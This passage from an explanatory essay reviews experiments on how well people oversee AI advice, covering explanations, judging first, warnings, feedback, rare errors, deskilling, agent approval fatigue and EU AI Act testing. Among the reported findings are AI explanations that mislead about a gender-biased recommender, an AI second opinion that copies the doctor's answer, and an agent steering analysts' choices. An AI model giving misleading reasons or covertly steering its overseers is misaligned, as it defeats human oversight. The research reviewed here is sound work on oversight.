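People who learned the true answers also relied on the algorithm less, but for them this made sense, because their own guesses were more accurate than the algorithm's in 14 of the 16 rounds. They had not necessarily become better at judging the algorithm, since each true answer also helped them estimate the next image. Someone who has just seen what 1,800 dots look like can judge whether the next image has more or fewer. A loan officer who learns that one applicant repaid gets no such clue about the next, so feedback may help less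 with lending than with estimating dots.

An earlier version of the paper, *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good* (2022), reported that the explanation made people's decisions worse. The 2025 version reports only that it did not improve them. The explanation group's guesses were still significantly less accurate, but the gap shrank a lot when the researchers left out implausibly low guesses. They suspect that the explanation confused or annoyed some participants.

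The 2025 version also adds a group of 302 people who received both kinds of help while the images alternated between uneven and even dots. The algorithm was accurate on the even images, and people's final guesses were closer to its estimates on those than on the uneven ones. The researchers take this as some evidence that people can adjust their reliance when the quality of advice varies. The measure is weak, though, because someone who ignored the algorithm and guessed well would also end up closer to an accurate estimate than to an inaccurate one.

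Biermann and colleagues point out that Article 14 of the AI Act, as proposed in 2021, covered explanation and training but did not mention feedback. Feedback is harder to provide than an explanation, because a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. The bank could still let loan officers practise on old loans whose outcomes it knows.

### Reasons that persuade without informing

The explanation in the dot experiment accurately described how the algorithm worked. A language model's written explanation may not be accurate, because the model can give plausible reasons for a recommendation that don't reflect how it reached that recommendation.

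Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, tested such reasons in a real MIT Solve competition for ideas to improve health equity. In the experiment, 72 experts and 156 other volunteers screened 48 submissions to decide which should go on to the next stage. They worked without AI, with pass-or-fail recommendations from GPT-4, or with recommendations and written reasons.

Screeners who saw recommendations were nine percentage points more likely to fail a submission than those who worked without AI. When GPT-4 based its recommendation on criteria that people could check against facts, adding reasons did not significantly change how often screeners followed it. On criteria that called for personal judgement, reasons made them follow it 12 points more often. This was true of both experts and non-experts.

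Nobody can say whether the extra agreement led to better choices, because the subjective criteria have no agreed right answers. But it is worrying that the reasons had most influence where screeners were least able to check them. Screeners who clicked more on GPT-4's factual objections also overrode them more often, especially when GPT-4 gave reasons. Reasons may help people who examine them closely, or screeners who already disagreed may have been looking for support.

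Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, gave people misleading explanations. Participants acted as hiring managers and chose between two candidates 60 times: 20 times without an AI, then 20 times with one, then 20 times without it. Whenever a man and a woman competed, the AI recommended the man for some participants and the woman for others. Half of the participants also saw an explanation, for example that the AI would have chosen the other candidate if that candidate's education score had been higher. This was false because the AI's choice depended only on gender.

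The explanations did not significantly change how often people followed the AI, which was about 70% of the time when candidates were similarly qualified. Only eight of the 294 participants in the analysis said they had noticed a bias. An explanation that cites education gives an overseer no reason to look for a pattern in gender.

The explanations did seem to affect people's choices once the AI was gone. Those who had seen only recommendations shifted towards the gender the AI had favoured, while those who had also seen explanations shifted away from it (p = 0.003 for the difference in pattern). The researchers suggest that the explanations provoked resistance. If so, people replaced one bias with another instead of judging candidates more fairly. The result comes from a subsample of 130 people and choices between equally qualified candidates, so it needs repeating.

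### Arguments for both answers

An AI could instead argue for each possible answer, which might stop people looking only for evidence that its recommendation is right. *Confirmation bias* tested this with 192 people, who each answered four hard two-option questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an artificial language. They answered alone, questioned a chatbot and then gave a final answer. They knew the chatbot was usually but not always right. Half first read its arguments for both answers.

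When the researchers asked the chatbot each question directly beforehand, it was right on three of the four questions each person received. People who had read both arguments moved less towards its answers. The average movement would take someone who started at 50% confidence in the chatbot's answer to 74% if they had read both arguments and 83% if they had not. People who had read both arguments were also right more often when the chatbot was wrong.

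This may mostly be a greater readiness to reject rather than better oversight. A planned test found no significant evidence that the arguments helped people move towards right answers more than towards wrong ones (p = 0.48). Final accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The chatbot alone scored 75%.

Some participants caught errors by questioning the chatbot. Participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the chatbot's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they drew out contradictions or pieced together the answer from several replies. In another 20, the chatbot switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation.

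In a second experiment, people checked a model's long answers by searching online, and some also received the model's guidance on how to check them. The guidance did not help overall. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after searching, even when the answers were wrong.

### Judging first, or waiting for the advice

Asking people to judge a case before they see the advice is the best-known form of cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos provided much of the early evidence for it in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the photographs.

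Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion. The researchers pooled these last three groups, which did not differ significantly from one another. The table shows how often people picked out the right ingredient:

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
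| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong but left overall accuracy almost unchanged, so it must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. The figures imply a drop from about 72% to 67% in those cases. That five-point loss applied to three quarters of the photographs, so it nearly cancelled out the 19-point gain on the other quarter.

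Forcing may still have helped people tell wrong suggestions from right ones. With it, they rejected 52% of wrong suggestions instead of 36%, and roughly 33% of right ones instead of 28%. But with about ten ingredients to choose from, many who rejected a wrong suggestion then made a different mistake. The same forcing might therefore be more useful in a yes-or-no decision. When the AI was wrong, only people who enjoyed effortful thinking were clearly helped by forcing to choose both the right ingredient and the best replacement.

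The experiment had too few people to distinguish the effect of judging first from the effects of waiting or asking for advice, so a bank can't conclude from it that its officers should judge first. Later results are mixed. Judging first made the veterinary radiologists agree less with advice, whether it was right or wrong, and it did not help the doctors in the heart-sound experiment.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared showing doctors an AI's analysis before and after they gave their own answers. The trial used 70 American doctors and a version of GPT-4 set up to work with them. The doctors diagnosed up to six written cases in an hour. One group saw the AI's analysis from the start. The other first answered using ordinary resources, such as medical databases, then saw the AI's analysis and kept or revised their answers.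 The AI could also list where its analysis agreed and disagreed with the doctor's.

Doctors averaged 75% before they saw any AI analysis, 82% after getting it as a second opinion and 85% when they saw it first. The AI alone averaged 87%. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026).

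The trial mainly measured how well doctors used good advice, because the researchers planted no errors and the AI usually did well. It doesn't show that seeing the advice first makes doctors better at catching errors. When doctors answered first, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. The trial can't show how many of those 12 drops they would have avoided by seeing the analysis first.

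Everett and colleagues also found that the AI sometimes followed the doctor's answer, despite instructions to analyse the case independently. Doctors who answered first had pasted their answers into the system. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A second opinion influenced by the first is less likely to correct it, so a bank that makes officers judge first should record their judgements without showing them to the AI.

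### Replacing a risk score with a yes or no

Overseers may also use advice better if it contains less detail. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors to approve or refuse simplified versions of real loan applications. Participants earned ten cents for approving a loan that the borrower had repaid or refusing one that the borrower had not. Some saw no AI advice, some saw the AI's estimate of the probability of repayment, and others saw only whether that probability was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%.

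People who learned only whether the probability was above 50% made the most accurate decisions. They were right four percentage points more often than people who saw the exact probability and six points more often than those without AI. They also decided about 7% faster than people who saw the exact probability.

Removing information can help when people misread it. Suppose the AI estimates that an applicant has a 55% chance of repaying a loan. If refusing someone who would repay is as bad as approving someone who wouldn't, a loan officer who knows nothing the AI doesn't should approve. But the officer may refuse because 55% sounds risky. If the officer sees only "above 50%", this applicant looks the same as one with a 95% chance, which pushes the officer towards approval.

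The threshold has to reflect the costs of mistakes. If a bad loan costs five times as much as turning away a good customer, approval makes sense only when the chance of repayment is above about 83%. A message based on a 50% threshold would then push officers towards approving bad loans.

This remedy works by getting people to follow the AI more consistently, which helped in this experiment because the specialists' own judgement added nothing to the AI's prediction. The four-point gain closed 40% of the gap between their decisions and the best possible use of the information, leaving them about six points short of what the AI's threshold would have achieved alone. The result is good evidence about presenting advice, but it doesn't show that people became better at spotting bad advice.

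In a bank where officers do know something extra, a yes-or-no message could make oversight harder. An officer who sees only "above 50%" can't tell when the AI's figure was a borderline 51%, which might have prompted a call to the applicant. The bank could keep the simple message and add a flag for borderline cases, although that would need its own test.

### Warnings, responsibility and training

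Warning people that an AI makes mistakes can lead them to check more without improving their decisions. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, gave 93 people an imperfect AI dashboard that assessed job applicants. In each of two tasks, participants chose five applicants from a pool of ten in which five were better suited to the job. Before they began, some participants read that the system could make errors, some that they were responsible for the decision, and the rest only general information.

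The warning had some effect on checking. In the first task, the warned group opened an average of 15.2 pages of more detailed information about the applicants, compared with 8.3 in the group given general information. Several other measures of checking did not differ significantly. The warned group chose an average of 4.39 suitable applicants out of five in both tasks, while the other group chose 4.10 in the first and 4.46 in the second. Neither difference was statistically significant.

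The warned participants nevertheless rated their own decisions more highly, perhaps because they felt they had been thorough. If an employer had asked its recruiters whether the warning helped, they would probably have said yes.

People who were told of their responsibility felt more responsible, but they didn't check significantly more or choose better. This matters because organisations often rely on making a named person accountable. The experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from real accountability, since nobody could lose a job over these choices. All the groups also chose more than four of the five suitable applicants on average, which left little room for improvement.

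When Kupfer and colleagues used a warning to make people check more, accuracy did not clearly improve. People who checked more did tend to choose better, which is partly why the researchers recommend warning users about errors, but conscientious or able people may do both.

Training in how AI works might help more than a short warning, because it can teach people what kinds of error to expect, but the evidence so far gives limited reason for confidence. Wrong advice still misled the doctors in the Pakistani trial after 20 hours of training, though that trial had no untrained group for comparison. Dreyfuss and Hoong cite older research, not specifically about AI, on teaching people to avoid errors of judgement. Most of it suggests that training works only if it is very extensive, and that any benefit is limited to the subject taught.

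A better test would assign the training at random and then give both groups a mix of right and wrong advice. If all the advice were wrong, a course that taught people to distrust everything would look like a success.

### Pay and immediate feedback

The clearest improvement in discrimination comes from an experiment that combined payment for accuracy with feedback. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) studies what it calls cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Across three experiments, 1,372 people worked on puzzles on which the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. They could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly.

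In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points when its answer was right and lowered it by 15 points when its answer was wrong. Access also made people more confident, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

More time did not help people resist wrong answers. In the second experiment, people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 74.6% of the time with no time limit and 72.3% with 30 seconds per puzzle. They did solve more puzzles with unlimited time, so an employer may still have good reason to allow it.

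In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The others received neither the bonuses nor the feedback. When participants consulted the chatbot, those with bonuses and feedback rejected its wrong answers more than twice as often as the others did, and accepted its right answers slightly more often.

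The rejection rates can be converted into *d′*, the measure of how well people tell wrong advice from right. The table does this for Shaw and Nave's experiment and, more roughly, for the experiment with meals:

| | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, no pay or feedback | 20% | 12% | 0.3 |
| Puzzles, pay and feedback | 42% | 8% | 1.2 |
| Meals, suggestion at once | 36% | about 28% | 0.2 |
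| Meals, cognitive forcing | 52% | about 33% | 0.5 |

The two tasks are too different to compare directly. But a general loss of trust can't explain the result of the puzzle experiment, because people with pay and feedback rejected less of the good advice. With cognitive forcing, people seem to have rejected more of both the good and the bad advice.

Shaw and Nave did not test pay and feedback separately, so either could have produced the improvement. Other experiments suggest feedback is the more likely cause. Feedback improved accuracy in the dot experiment without extra pay, whereas offering the chest X-ray radiologists a bonus made no significant difference. Telling people about a possible £6 bonus had no significant effect in *Confirmation bias* either. That was a poor test of pay, however, because people earned the bonus only if the chatbot became at least ten percentage points more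 accurate by imitating how they had questioned it, and nobody achieved this.

Paying people to be accurate also doesn't remove every unwanted effect of advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people were less willing to admit ignorance when they had AI advice, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. An overseer who stops saying "I don't know" may also stop passing difficult cases to a colleague.

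Shaw and Nave's participants who received pay and feedback may have rejected more wrong chatbot answers partly because they worked harder on the puzzles themselves. Without the chatbot, they were right 64.2% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the others. When the chatbot was available and wrong, their accuracy still fell to 45.5%, a drop of about 19 percentage points. Accuracy among the others fell to 30.7%.

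## How far do experimental results carry over to everyday work?

Experiments probably overstate how well overseers catch an AI's mistakes in everyday work, mainly because mistakes are rarer there and the job lasts far longer than a test. Some differences have the opposite effect, since overseers at work can often ask colleagues and use information that an experiment leaves out. Few studies have measured the same people in both settings, so the size of the gap is largely unknown.

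### Rare errors are easier to miss

Researchers often make the AI wrong in a fifth or more of cases to get enough data, but a bank's AI might be wrong in 2%. People are more likely to miss what they're searching for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a simulated baggage-screening task cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of targets that people missed rose fourfold when the proportion of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of the same problem in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards.

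Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured how the rarity of cancer affects its detection in a working clinic. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service, slowly enough to keep cancer rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher share of the cancers in the clinic, where the miss rate was as high as 30% according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The session differed from the clinic in other ways too, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Still, the session alone would have overstated how well the radiologists detected cancer in their daily work.

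Part of the effect comes from a change of threshold, as people who rarely find anything become readier to answer that nothing is there, which can be sensible. The loan officers in the earlier example could tell wrong recommendations from right ones with a *d′* of 1.39. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time and all mistakes are equally bad, they will make the most right decisions with a threshold that catches 38% of its errors. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, the best threshold catches only about 2% of its errors, because most recommendations that look suspicious are right.

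Real officers probably don't adjust this far, but a low detection rate at work doesn't necessarily mean they have become careless. If accepting a wrong recommendation were 20 times as bad as rejecting a right one, an officer using the best threshold for the AI with a 2% error rate would catch 52% of its errors but also reject 9% of its right recommendations. A bank that wants its officers to catch rare errors therefore has to accept many more mistaken overrides.

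Most of this research concerns visual search, which is a different task from reading a loan file. The closest tests with AI advice use computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. *The message matters* found that changing the software's yes-or-no recommendations affected how well people detected rare cancers. In that study the rare event was the cancer, whereas an overseer looks for a conflict between the AI's advice and the evidence. People probably also miss a larger share of an AI's mistakes when these are rare, but the evidence for this is mostly indirect.

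### Months of good performance

A loan officer might make as many decisions in a few days as each participant makes in a typical trial. Over months, officers might stop checking an AI that is nearly always right, start ignoring one that raises too many false alarms, or learn when to believe the AI. Wang and Baiocchi point out that the first two changes can look the same in a trial, since both reduce the benefit of advice. They suggest interviewing participants to find out which has happened. Some systems may also do harm at first but help once people have learned to use them, in which case a short experiment would underestimate their benefit.

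In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people's reliance on an AI grew more when it gave direct answers than when it supported their deliberation. When the AI later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors. The article gives no figures, so it's hard to say how much this matters. But the findings suggest that an experiment could favour the wrong design if it ended before the errors began, because direct answers save time from the first day.

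The order of cases also matters. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people's early interactions with a system strongly shape how they use it later. Participants who see a seeded error in their first few cases may stay wary for the rest of the session, while an officer at work may see dozens of good recommendations before the first bad one.

Overseers could also lose the skill they need to judge a case themselves. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where an AI can highlight possible polyps on the screen as doctors inspect the bowel with a camera. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after,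 the rate was 22.4% in the colonoscopies they did without the AI.

The drop is worrying (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points), but the study was observational, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have varied with the season.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

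| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. This trial wasn't randomised either, and every doctor went through the phases in the same order. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden some loss of skill, and three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The Polish doctors also did some procedures without the AI while their centres still used it in others, which may affect attention differently from removing it altogether. Loss of skill is a reasonable concern, but nobody has established how common it is.

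### Artificial conditions

Participants know that researchers are scoring them, so they may check the AI's output more carefully than they would at work. Because no real applicant or patient is affected, they may make less effort, but they may also be more willing to contradict the AI, since nobody can blame them for it.

The evidence on time pressure is mixed. A countdown made pathologists rely more on an AI's estimates of tumour cells, but a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle made little difference to how often Shaw and Nave's participants followed wrong answers. Neither experiment reproduced the pressure of working under productivity targets for a year. Spatola argues that in offices with such targets, accepting the AI's output becomes reasonable because questioning it takes time and brings the employee little reward.

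The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions for labelling data and were less likely to correct wrong ones when this took even a little extra work. Participants in many oversight experiments can reject a recommendation with one click, whereas a loan officer may have to write a justification and get a supervisor's signature. People will therefore probably override the AI more often, both correctly and mistakenly, in an experiment without that paperwork than they would at the bank.

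Other omissions make overseers look worse than they are. The call screeners in Allegheny County could read a family's records in a separate system, which may be why they investigated many reports that their faulty tool had scored too low. An experiment that showed them only the score would have removed their best means of catching the fault. The effect of leaving out colleagues is harder to predict, because a colleague might spot a mistake that the officer missed or might say that the score is always right. A bank can't add up these effects to correct a laboratory result, because researchers have rarely measured more than one of them on the same task.

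### When staff stop using the tool

In most experiments, everyone in the AI group sees the AI's advice, but staff at work can choose not to use the tool. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, tested an AI stethoscope in UK general practices. It records the heart's sounds and electrical activity for 15 seconds, and algorithms then check for signs of a weakly pumping heart, an irregular rhythm or valve disease. The researchers randomly chose 96 practices to receive the stethoscopes and training, while another 109 carried on as usual.

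After 12 months, the practices with stethoscopes had diagnosed new cases of heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). The device may have failed to raise detection because doctors seldom used it. They recorded 12,725 examinations with it in practices that had 701,933 registered patients, so at most 1.8% of patients were examined this way. In *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Medcalf quotes one of the researchers as saying that use declined in some practices because the device added steps and did not work well with their record systems.

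Patients whom doctors examined with the stethoscope were nearly twice as likely to receive a new diagnosis of heart failure as other patients. This doesn't show that the device works when doctors use it, because the researchers randomised only the practices, and doctors chose which patients to examine, presumably those with symptoms.

Suppose a practice has 1,000 patients, 100 of them short of breath. Ten of the breathless patients and nine of the others will be diagnosed with heart failure whether or not anyone uses the stethoscope. If doctors use it on 50 typical breathless patients, five of them (10%) will be diagnosed, compared with 14 of the other 950 patients (1.5%). The stethoscope will seem to raise detection almost sevenfold even though it has no effect. Statistical adjustment can account for recorded symptoms, but not for a doctor's unrecorded suspicion that a patient is ill.

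An intention-to-treat analysis, which compares all the practices as originally assigned, avoids this problem. Researchers can also estimate the effect among users by dividing the difference in outcomes between the two groups by the difference in use. This keeps the benefit of randomisation, but with so little use the estimate would be very imprecise.

The trial measured diagnoses and didn't test whether doctors caught the AI's mistakes, but aids to oversight could fail in the same way. If a bank gives its officers a screen that explains each score, and most officers stop opening it after a month, a laboratory test in which everyone read the explanations will be a poor guide to the bank's decisions.

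### One model, one screen and one group of staff

Even a realistic experiment tests only one version of an AI. As the break-even calculation showed, the same officers can improve one AI's decisions and make a more accurate AI's decisions worse. An update might also change the kind of mistake the AI makes. An old system might refuse an applicant because of a misplaced decimal point that any officer would notice, while a newer one might make fewer errors but give a convincing reason for each.

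Results also depend on what the screen shows and who is using it. The loan specialists decided better with a yes-or-no message than with an exact probability. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gave cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and members of the public the same identification task. Participants made a first identification, saw advice and could then change their answer. Switching to follow wrong advice was more than twice as common in one group as in the other (9.0% against 3.9%). A bank that relies on a test of another bank's officers therefore can't know whether its own would do better or worse.

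### Choices with no agreed right answer

Many decisions at work have several defensible answers, so researchers can't count how often people accept wrong advice, but they can still measure how much the AI influences the choice. In a trial described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to carry out a statistical analysis with Claude Code. Claude Code is an AI agent, a system that carries out many-step tasks by itself, in this case by writing and running code. Anthropic both makes Claude Code and ran the trial.

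The analysts had to advise an imaginary farming cooperative on whether to expand an advisory programme for farmers. They made four choices, each between two reasonable options. For example, they could measure productivity by harvest per hectare or per unit of cost, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*. Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin toss decided which option each agent would argue for. The agents had instructions not to distort the data and to change their position if the evidence contradicted it.

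The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Since the coin toss was fair, they would have done so about 50% of the time without the agent's influence. An 86% rate is what we would expect if the agent determined 72% of the choices and the analysts made the other 28% independently, agreeing with it by chance in half of those. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives rates for the separate choices, ranging from 81% for which farms to include to 92% for how to measure productivity.

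Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that even analysts who already had a view changed their choice 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. Afterwards, 77% of the analysts used the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% said where the arguments came from. An employer reading their explanations would have seen little sign of the agent's influence.

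The agent seemed to have less influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expansion, 54% of analysts recommended expanding the programme, compared with 36% when it did not. With about 25 analysts in each group, that gap has a margin of error of about 27 points, so it could be due to chance. The analysts also had a numerical threshold to guide this decision, although the agent's earlier advice could have affected the numbers they compared with the threshold.

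Following the agent was not necessarily a mistake, because both options were reasonable and the agent may have given good reasons. In the trial, the analysts had the final say but did not make most of the choices independently. That could matter if many organisations use the same model, since its tendencies would then tilt all their analyses in the same direction. Three of the 50 analysts made serious methodological errors, compared with six of the 11 who worked without an agent. Those 11 had chosen to work that way and had less experience on average, so the comparison doesn't show that the agent prevented errors.

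The 86% figure may be higher than the rate in ordinary work. UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases* notes that the trial covered one task and that the researchers set the agents to support an option. An agent that presented both options evenly might have had less influence. The method is still useful because it doesn't require a known right answer. A bank could use it to find out whether its officers or its AI decide borderline loans.

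### Supervising agents that take many actions

An agent may take hundreds of actions in one task, and its overseer can't give each the attention that a loan officer gives an application. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions per task and one action in 1,000 is seriously wrong. About 18% of tasks will then contain at least one serious error, but someone reviewing every action will see an average of 999 sound ones for each bad one. Spending ten seconds on each action would take about 33 minutes per task. If the low-prevalence effect applies here, and reliance grows as it did in Spatola's research, the results of most experiments with single recommendations will overstate how well people oversee agents.

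Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who approve an AI agent's actions develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. The user also has two jobs, getting the task done and watching for harm, and approving an action immediately advances the first. This position paper draws on older research into automation and on early reports from users. It makes a strong case for concern but doesn't measure how many harmful actions people let through.

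Direct evidence about daily practice comes mostly from interviews. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who use software agents, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some treated code as correct if it passed its tests, although faulty code can pass its tests. The developers also did much of their oversight before the agent started, by restricting what it could do and agreeing on a plan with it.

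Experiments that score only the review of finished output miss what developers do earlier, which may prevent more errors than the review catches. But developers can't say in interviews how many errors they missed, because they don't know. A trial could randomly give some developers an AI agent with a known fault and record whether they prevented the resulting errors, noticed them during the work or found them afterwards.

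The analysts' trial raises another problem, which such a test would not reveal. An agent's early choice about how to measure something can affect every later number, so a person who checks each later step carefully may find nothing wrong. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), about AI developers that let agents do their research, proposes measuring how far people use their own judgement when they authorise decisions, which a signature alone wouldn't show.

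### Longer trials and test cases in live work

A longer trial can show how oversight changes as people get used to an AI. With monthly changes over a year, Wang and Baiocchi's proposed design needs at least 24 groups: one that always has the AI, one that never does, 11 that start using it in different months and 11 that stop. A bank with 200 officers could put about eight in each group. For a smaller bank, Wang and Baiocchi's analysis supports a simple comparison between officers with and without the AI, which measures the total effect more precisely but can't separate habit from loss of skill.

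Adding test cases to live work, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms in the clinic, addresses the problems of both rarity and artificial conditions. Suppose a bank has 200 officers who each handle 200 applications a month, and the AI is wrong in 2% of them. Each month, the bank adds two fictitious applications to every officer's queue, one with a wrong recommendation to measure over-reliance and one with a right recommendation to measure under-reliance. This raises the share of wrong recommendations only from 2% to about 2.5%. After a year, the bank has 2,400 responses to the wrong recommendations it added. If the officers' responses are as similar as in the earlier example (an ICC of 0.1), it can estimate their detection rate to within about three percentage points.

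The bank could also hide the recommendation on some fictitious applications to find out how officers decide alone. These applications must look real, because an officer who recognises a test will treat it as one. The bank would also learn little from them about kinds of error it hasn't thought to include.

Test cases are more promising for measuring oversight than for curing inattention. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them was no better at catching cancers than having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier attempt to reduce misses by seven methods. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. Adding a second officer may not catch what the first one missed, because people who all see few positive cases can come to make the same mistakes,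 as *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) warns.

A bank should repeat the measurement whenever it changes the AI or the screen. If it gives everyone the new version on the same day, a busy season or a change in applicants could affect the result. It could instead give the new version to a random half of its officers for three months and continue the monthly test cases. With 100 officers in each half, the margin of error on the difference in detection rates would be about nine percentage points. The bank would probably notice if detection fell from 50% to 35%, but it could easily miss a fall to 45%. It should therefore keep using the test cases after everyone has the new version.

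## Should the law require proof that oversight works?

EU law doesn't clearly require providers of high-risk AI to show that people can oversee it effectively, and there is a good case for requiring this. The case for making every provider run a randomised trial is weaker, because a cheaper test can answer part of the question and no provider's trial can show how well oversight will work at each bank or hospital that buys the system.

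### Walter's proposal

In *Human Oversight Done Right* (2023), a policy brief written while the AI Act was still a draft, Johannes Walter proposed compulsory tests of human oversight for every high-risk use of AI. Walter works at ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, and was one of the researchers behind the dot-guessing experiment. The tests would be part of the conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on sale. They would show whether people can judge the quality of the AI's advice and overrule it when necessary. Where possible, they would also show whether aids such as feedback on past decisions help people do this.

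The simplest test in the brief compares outcomes under human oversight with those that would have occurred without human intervention. A bank could do this without random assignment by scoring both the AI's recommendations and its own officers' final decisions on past applications.

In an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, Walter calls for randomised controlled trials to find out whether and how oversight can succeed. A trial could also show whether officers decide better with the AI than without it, and whether a different screen or a training course helps them.

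The two texts differ on what should follow if oversight fails. The brief says that nobody should rely on oversight that fails, and that the Act should include a way to limit or prohibit it. The article says that if oversight can't prevent an AI's biases, nobody should use the system in its current form. These remedies suit different failures. If officers make a good AI's decisions worse, removing their routine review may help applicants. If officers can't catch a discriminatory AI's mistakes, removing their review would leave all the discrimination in place, so the bank should stop using the AI.

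The brief also claims, too strongly, that the draft Act gave no consideration to human error in supervising AI. The draft had a provision on keeping overseers aware of automation bias, and *Automation Bias & the Proposal of the EU-Regulation on AI* (2022) had discussed it a year before the brief. However, the provision covered only over-reliance, and the draft did not require tests of whether overseers who know about automation bias can resist it. Walter's wider point, that lawmakers were relying on oversight without evidence that it would work, therefore still holds.

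### Green's argument and alternative

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) argues that oversight rules can do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. He contends that the rules create a false sense of security and help vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for harm. An agency that would hesitate to let software stop someone's benefits may go ahead if a case handler has to approve each decision. When the software makes a mistake, the agency can blame the case handler, and the vendor can say that its product only made a recommendation.

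In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, letting people adjust a model's estimates made them more willing to use it but slightly less accurate. That fits this argument, but the experiment can't show how often officials adopt bad systems because they expect a person to catch the mistakes.

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review these justifications through a democratic process and could reject them. Green's proposal still allows human oversight that is supported by evidence, although Walter's brief cites Green as someone who would abandon oversight altogether.

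The two proposals call for similar evidence from different organisations. Walter would make it part of the product's assessment, while Green would require it from the agency that wants to use the product. Green would also let the public reject a system for reasons that no trial can test. For example, a town might decide that nobody should lose benefits because of a prediction, however well its case handlers catch errors. But Green's proposal applies only to government, so a private bank could still adopt a credit score without anyone's approval.

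### What the adopted Act says about testing

Article 9 of the adopted Act comes closest to requiring the evidence that Walter wants. Providers must test high-risk systems before selling them, to ensure that they meet the Act's requirements, including Article 14's requirement that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must choose suitable metrics and thresholds before they test. They must also consider what knowledge, experience and training they can expect the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to have.

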